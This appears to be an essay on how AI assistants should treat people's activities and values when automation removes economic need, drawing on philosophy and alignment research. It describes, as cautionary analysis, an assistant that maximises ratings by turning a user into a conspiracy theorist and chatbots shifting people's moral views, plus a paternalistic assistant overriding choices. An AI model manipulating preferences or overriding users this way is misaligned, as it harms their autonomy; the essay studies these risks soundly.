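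In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people need terminal ends partly because ends give them something worthwhile to do. Work done as a means to an end can also be valuable in itself, because a life without purposeful activity would be empty. If he is right, giving people everything they were working towards could deprive them of purposeful activity, which they may have wanted just as much, even if they had never thought of it as a separate want.

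### Whether chosen obstacles are enough

One answer is to put the obstacles back. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers accept a rule against carrying the ball to the hole because the rule makes golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia where machines supply everything people need. People there could still build houses or make scientific discoveries, but they would be playing a game, since nobody would need the results. A mathematician who declines to read an AI's proof and looks for another one is already doing something similar.

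John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, defends a future of this kind in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that automation cuts the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. He thinks people could still flourish in games and virtual worlds where the practical stakes are low, because the skills they develop and the friends they make there would be real.

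Chess supports his view. When computers allowed professionals to memorise the best opening moves before a game, some players turned to freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Magnus Carlsen, who gave up his world title in 2023 for lack of motivation, helped to promote it. Problems that have already been solved can also be absorbing. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers (2026) recalls trying at about 11 to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He failed but learned a lot. However, he didn't know that anyone had proved it, and might have tried less hard if he had known.

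Chosen obstacles may not satisfy someone who wants to contribute. Suits recognized this near the end of his book, where the Grasshopper foresees that some people in utopia will decide life isn't worth living if it is only a game, and will persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines. Danaher can reply that difficulty and skill give an achievement much of its value, whatever it produces. That may be true, and it would help the doctoral student who loves failing at lemmas, but not someone who wanted to cure a disease and cared more about the cure than the difficulty of finding it.

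The same problem follows from Frankfurt's argument that useful activity requires an end the person cares about. Players do come to care intensely about winning, though, even if they took up the game just to pass the time. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers going further by using technology to give people a strong desire to reach some goal by their own efforts. This would give them a real purpose, but it would replace Dana's wish to help her clients with a different one, and she might reasonably object beforehand.

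Even people who want only the struggle may find it hard to keep. One survey respondent got into the habit of asking AI to explain arguments, and found it harder each time to go back to working them out alone. Other people can also take the struggle away. One research group had agreed to work on some problems with little help from AI, and presented the work to a visiting graduate student. The student then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. Chess players and organisers avoid this by enforcing rules against using programs during a game. Mathematicians have no such agreement, though one respondent said they would keep to one strictly if it existed.

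Being needed is the hardest of these wants to satisfy artificially. Someone could sabotage the clients' software so that they had to call Dana, but that would harm the clients, and she would presumably be horrified to find out. Bostrom suggests a better source of purpose, since people sometimes want a particular person to do something. If Dana's sister wants Dana to cook a birthday dinner, then Dana is needed. But if her sister asks only to make Dana feel needed, she doesn't really need the dinner, and Dana may notice.

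## What an AI system should do while the answer is uncertain

An assistant has to act before it knows which of Dana's activities she values for their own sake. Even a perfect forecast of what she would keep doing would not settle how the assistant should treat her, because what people keep doing does not always match what they want to keep doing.

### Two ways for a value to survive

Dana took up a game on her phone to pass the time on the bus to work. Suppose AI secures her income and she stops taking the bus, but she now plays for three hours a day and wishes she didn't. She also used to talk every weekday to Ruth, who shared her office, so they never had to arrange to meet. When both stop working, they mean to call each other, but they lose touch within two years. Dana would be sorry if she thought about it, but nothing in her week reminds her of Ruth.

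She still plays the game but no longer keeps up her friendship with Ruth, though she would endorse keeping it if she reflected. An assistant that only predicted her behaviour could be right about both, and would then buy her more of the game and remove Ruth's birthday from the calendar.

Reflection can mislead too. Dana might disapprove of spending an afternoon watching television only because her parents thought idleness was a vice. Still, her considered view is better evidence of what an assistant should protect than persistence, which mostly shows what she will ask for.

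### What she would want if she knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes relying on a kind of idealised reflection. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a sense, they want box B. He extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. He proposed this for humanity as a whole, and a powerful AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but the idea also applies to one person. A Dana who had foreseen losing Ruth would probably have asked for a monthly reminder to call.

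The diamond is an easy case because everyone agrees on which fact is missing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, class extrapolated volition among approaches that pick one "privileged" reward function and judge everything by it. They don't object to this if the choice is good, but choosing requires a view about which version of a person has authority. They also note that people may never reach the state of mind they aspire to, in which case nobody could check the extrapolation by asking them.

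The philosopher David Sobel raised a further difficulty for such theories in 1994. What it is like to live some lives depends partly on never having lived another way. Dana can't fully know both what it is like to depend on her clients' fees and what it is like never to have needed money, so a fully informed Dana may not be possible.

Serving a privileged reward function can also make the person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to dislike the life and rate each further period of it at −10. An assistant that treated his original ambition as the correct standard would keep him writing anyway.

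### What people could agree an assistant should do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Different AI systems would have different standards, much as we expect different things from an accountant and a nurse. The paper argues against aiming to match people's preferences because people construct them from reasons and values, and because preferences change and conflict between contexts.

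This approach is contractual, because a standard gets its authority from people's agreement. For example, Dana and her neighbours might agree that an assistant must warn people before it ends an arrangement they can't restore. They could agree on that without knowing whether Dana values bookkeeping for its own sake or trusting anyone's prediction of what her idealised self would want.

But the assistant can't learn from an agreed standard how likely she is to miss her work, so it still needs the evidence that a value learner would collect. People also have little experience of life without economic need to base an agreement on, and would have to revise it as they learned.

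### When removing a need changes the person

Supplying Dana's dinners would test whether she likes cooking, but months of deliveries may also change how she feels about it. Her later choices would then not show what she wanted before the deliveries began.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change a person's reward function. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Three rounds total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead.

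A milder version of this could happen to Dana. Suppose a week of cooking is worth 3 to her and a week of delivered dinners is worth 1. After ten weeks of deliveries, she is out of practice and has lost interest, so a week of deliveries is now worth 4 to her and a week of cooking is worth 0. The better choice for the coming year depends on whether we use her ratings from before or after those ten weeks.

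| Whose ratings count | 52 weeks of cooking | 52 weeks of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's in each week | 156 | 178 |
| Dana's at the start | 156 | 52 |
| Dana's at the end | 156 | 208 |

An assistant using the first or third row would choose deliveries. A year later, Dana would no longer cook and would say she doesn't miss it. The assistant would see this whether she had valued cooking for itself or had only cooked to get dinner, so it wouldn't prove that the assistant was right, even though it would look like proof.

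Using the second row protects her cooking, but would also hold her to her present tastes even if she had good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious rule lets a system act only if no version of the person would be worse off than if it did nothing. Deliveries fail that test because today's Dana would be worse off with them, so the assistant would do nothing. These problems remain in their model even though the system has the exact reward function of every version of the person.

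They also point out that the same numbers are consistent with the influence being welcome. Dana might have talked herself into enjoying a chore she couldn't escape, as people with adaptive preferences do, and the deliveries might have freed her from it. The table doesn't show whether this happened or she lost a craft she loved.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this work in *Constructive Alignment* by proposing limits on how a system may change people. They would cap how far and how fast it shifts someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as how the person would have changed without the system. They would also require that the person have little cause to regret the change later, and that the system keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

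After a year of deliveries, Dana judges them with preferences they helped shape, so her lack of regret proves little. The cap therefore matters most, but Kanwal and Tran leave its size and the baseline for others to settle. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, because someone like Dana with her game may need help to change. A baseline is even harder to define when AI changes the whole economy, because the world in which Dana would have lived without AI no longer exists.

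Experiments show that conversation alone can shift people's values, though the results differ on how long the shift lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgments, and that the shift lasted 14 days. The shift reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had faded by the next task, perhaps because those chatbots were not arguing for anything.

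*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an assistant should accept a changed preference as the person's own depends on what caused the change. A later preference should count if it reflects more thought, but perhaps not if the person has stopped considering all the information. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI, uses similar criteria. It does not count a change as a distortion if the user has thought the new view through and feels that it represents them, or if the change follows from correcting a factual mistake.

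Dana would meet the second criterion if she stopped saving because she learned that the law guaranteed her income, but she would meet neither if she stopped cooking because she was out of practice. The first criterion is less reliable, because successful manipulation could also make her feel that the new view was her own.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Suppose Dana has a secure income and her assistant puts the chance that she values bookkeeping for itself at 0.3. The assistant could hand all her clients to software or renew their contracts for another year. Taking away work she values for itself would harm her by 10 units, while keeping her in work she cares nothing about would harm her by 2.

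- Handing the clients over has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- Renewing the contracts has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

The assistant should renew them, even though bookkeeping is probably only a means. With these losses, renewing is better whenever the chance that bookkeeping is an end exceeds one in six. But if a year of pointless work were a loss of 5 for her, renewing would have an expected loss of 3.5, and handing the clients over would be better.

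Usually a better option than either is to supply the benefit and leave the person free to continue the activity. The assistant could put every client on monthly terms, so that Dana can drop or keep any of them. Suppose the bother of deciding leaves her worse off by 0.5, whatever her motive. A fourth option is a trial in which software takes over for three months and Dana can ask for her clients back. The chance that she asks is 90% if bookkeeping is an end for her and 20% if it is only a means, perhaps because she is bored.

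| Option | Loss if it is an end (chance 0.3) | Loss if it is only a means (chance 0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the clients over | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Renew the contracts | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Monthly terms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trial, then follow her choice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58, plus the cost of the trial |

Monthly terms do best here, but keeping an activity open to each person doesn't help if it needs many people. In an office of six, for example, two people might come only for the pay, while the other four enjoy the company, but only when at least four others are there. Once everyone has an income without working, the first two leave. Each of the remaining four then has only three companions, so they leave too. These four have lost something they valued as an end, even though everyone is still allowed to come in.

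The same could happen to bookkeeping if most clients moved to software and the trade disappeared. If the chance of that is c, the expected loss from monthly terms rises to 0.5 + 2.85c, which exceeds the expected loss from renewing the contracts once c is above about 32%. Assistants that each served one person well would not prevent the office from emptying. They would have to coordinate, for example by asking all six people whether they would come in on Tuesdays if the others did.

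A trial is useful when leaving the activity open is impractical, for instance because the clients insist on one arrangement for everyone. It reduces the expected loss from 1.4 to 0.58, so it is better than renewing the contracts if running it adds less than 0.82 to the loss. But it must be reversible, and after three months Dana's knowledge of tax rules may be out of date and her clients may not want to switch back. If the chance that she couldn't return is more than about 30%, renewing the contracts is better even if running the trial adds no loss.

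The trial may also change her. Suppose three months away from bookkeeping dulls her interest, so that even if bookkeeping was an end for her, there is only a 50% chance that she asks for her clients back. If she doesn't ask, the chance that it was an end is still 21%. That is above the one-in-six threshold, so the assistant should restore her clients whether or not she asks, and the trial doesn't help it decide.

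A shorter trial would change her less, but in the first few weeks she may act from habit or not yet trust her new income. Handing over half the clients might work better, because she would keep her skills while finding out what the free time is like.

### What developers ask of their systems

Two AI companies published guidance in 2026 on how their models should treat a request when the person's deeper aims may differ from it. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to the goals behind them, while respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When people come to rely on Claude, Anthropic's test is whether they would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. For example, some people who ask for code want to learn to write it, and others just want the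 code. The test concerns survival in the second sense, because a skill can lapse even though its owner would have wanted to keep it.

In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants.

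*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage most directly relevant to Dana. OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how people might respond if they learned facts they had overlooked or had a chance to think again. For instance, someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so the model can raise that possibility. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

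OpenAI therefore lets its models use something like Yudkowsky's extrapolation to decide what to mention, but not to overrule anyone. If Dana asked to move all her clients to software, an assistant following either company's guidance could remind her that she once said she would miss two of them, and then do as she decided. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. In one difficult case, a need disappears without anyone making a request. If Dana's clients leave on their own, she may never give an instruction that prompts the assistant to ask what she will miss.

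### Paternalism and outdated means

An assistant that held back Dana's deliveries to keep her cooking would be obstructing her because of a guess about what was good for her. She could fairly call that paternalistic, and the guess might be wrong. But an assistant can also do harm by continuing to serve needs people no longer have. If it had recorded a means as an end, it might keep sending Dana to queue for food she already had.

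Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how such loyalty can hold people back. In their model the environment changes steadily, and the values that suit it change too. People adapt, but their assistants pull them towards a record of their past values. In the long run, people lag behind the environment by

lag = speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

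Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls, λ is how fast its record catches up with the person, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the paper's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 times when the assistant doesn't pull. Updating the record five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24 times the speed of change. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people with strongly pulling assistants stayed badly adapted, and they kept using the assistants because the two still agreed.

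The formula is a good argument for updating quickly, but a weak one against protecting old activities. In the model, assistants can influence people's values only by pulling them towards the past, so a stronger pull always makes things worse. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that each environment has a best set of values and that people do better the closer they are to it. But someone who enjoys cooking is not badly adapted if she keeps doing it when nobody needs to.

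Paternalism is much less of an objection when an assistant only preserves an option. Dana's assistant can have dinner delivered and still keep the kitchen stocked, or suggest calling Ruth and accept a no. If it preserves an activity needlessly, she loses a little shelf space or a few seconds, which is far less than she would lose if it wrongly let the activity go.

The phone game is harder because Dana disagrees with herself. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. If Dana had set a half-hour daily limit and asked at midnight to lift it, the assistant would override one of her requests whether it agreed or refused. She could avoid some of this conflict by deciding in advance how the limit can be changed, for example by having any change take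 effect the next morning. The assistant would then be enforcing her own decision, and she could still change her mind.

Her ten-year-old niece has no settled view of work or skill for an assistant to consult, and anything the assistant does will help to form one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. By that standard, an assistant could encourage her to keep practising the piano through the dull months and leave her free to give it up when she is older.
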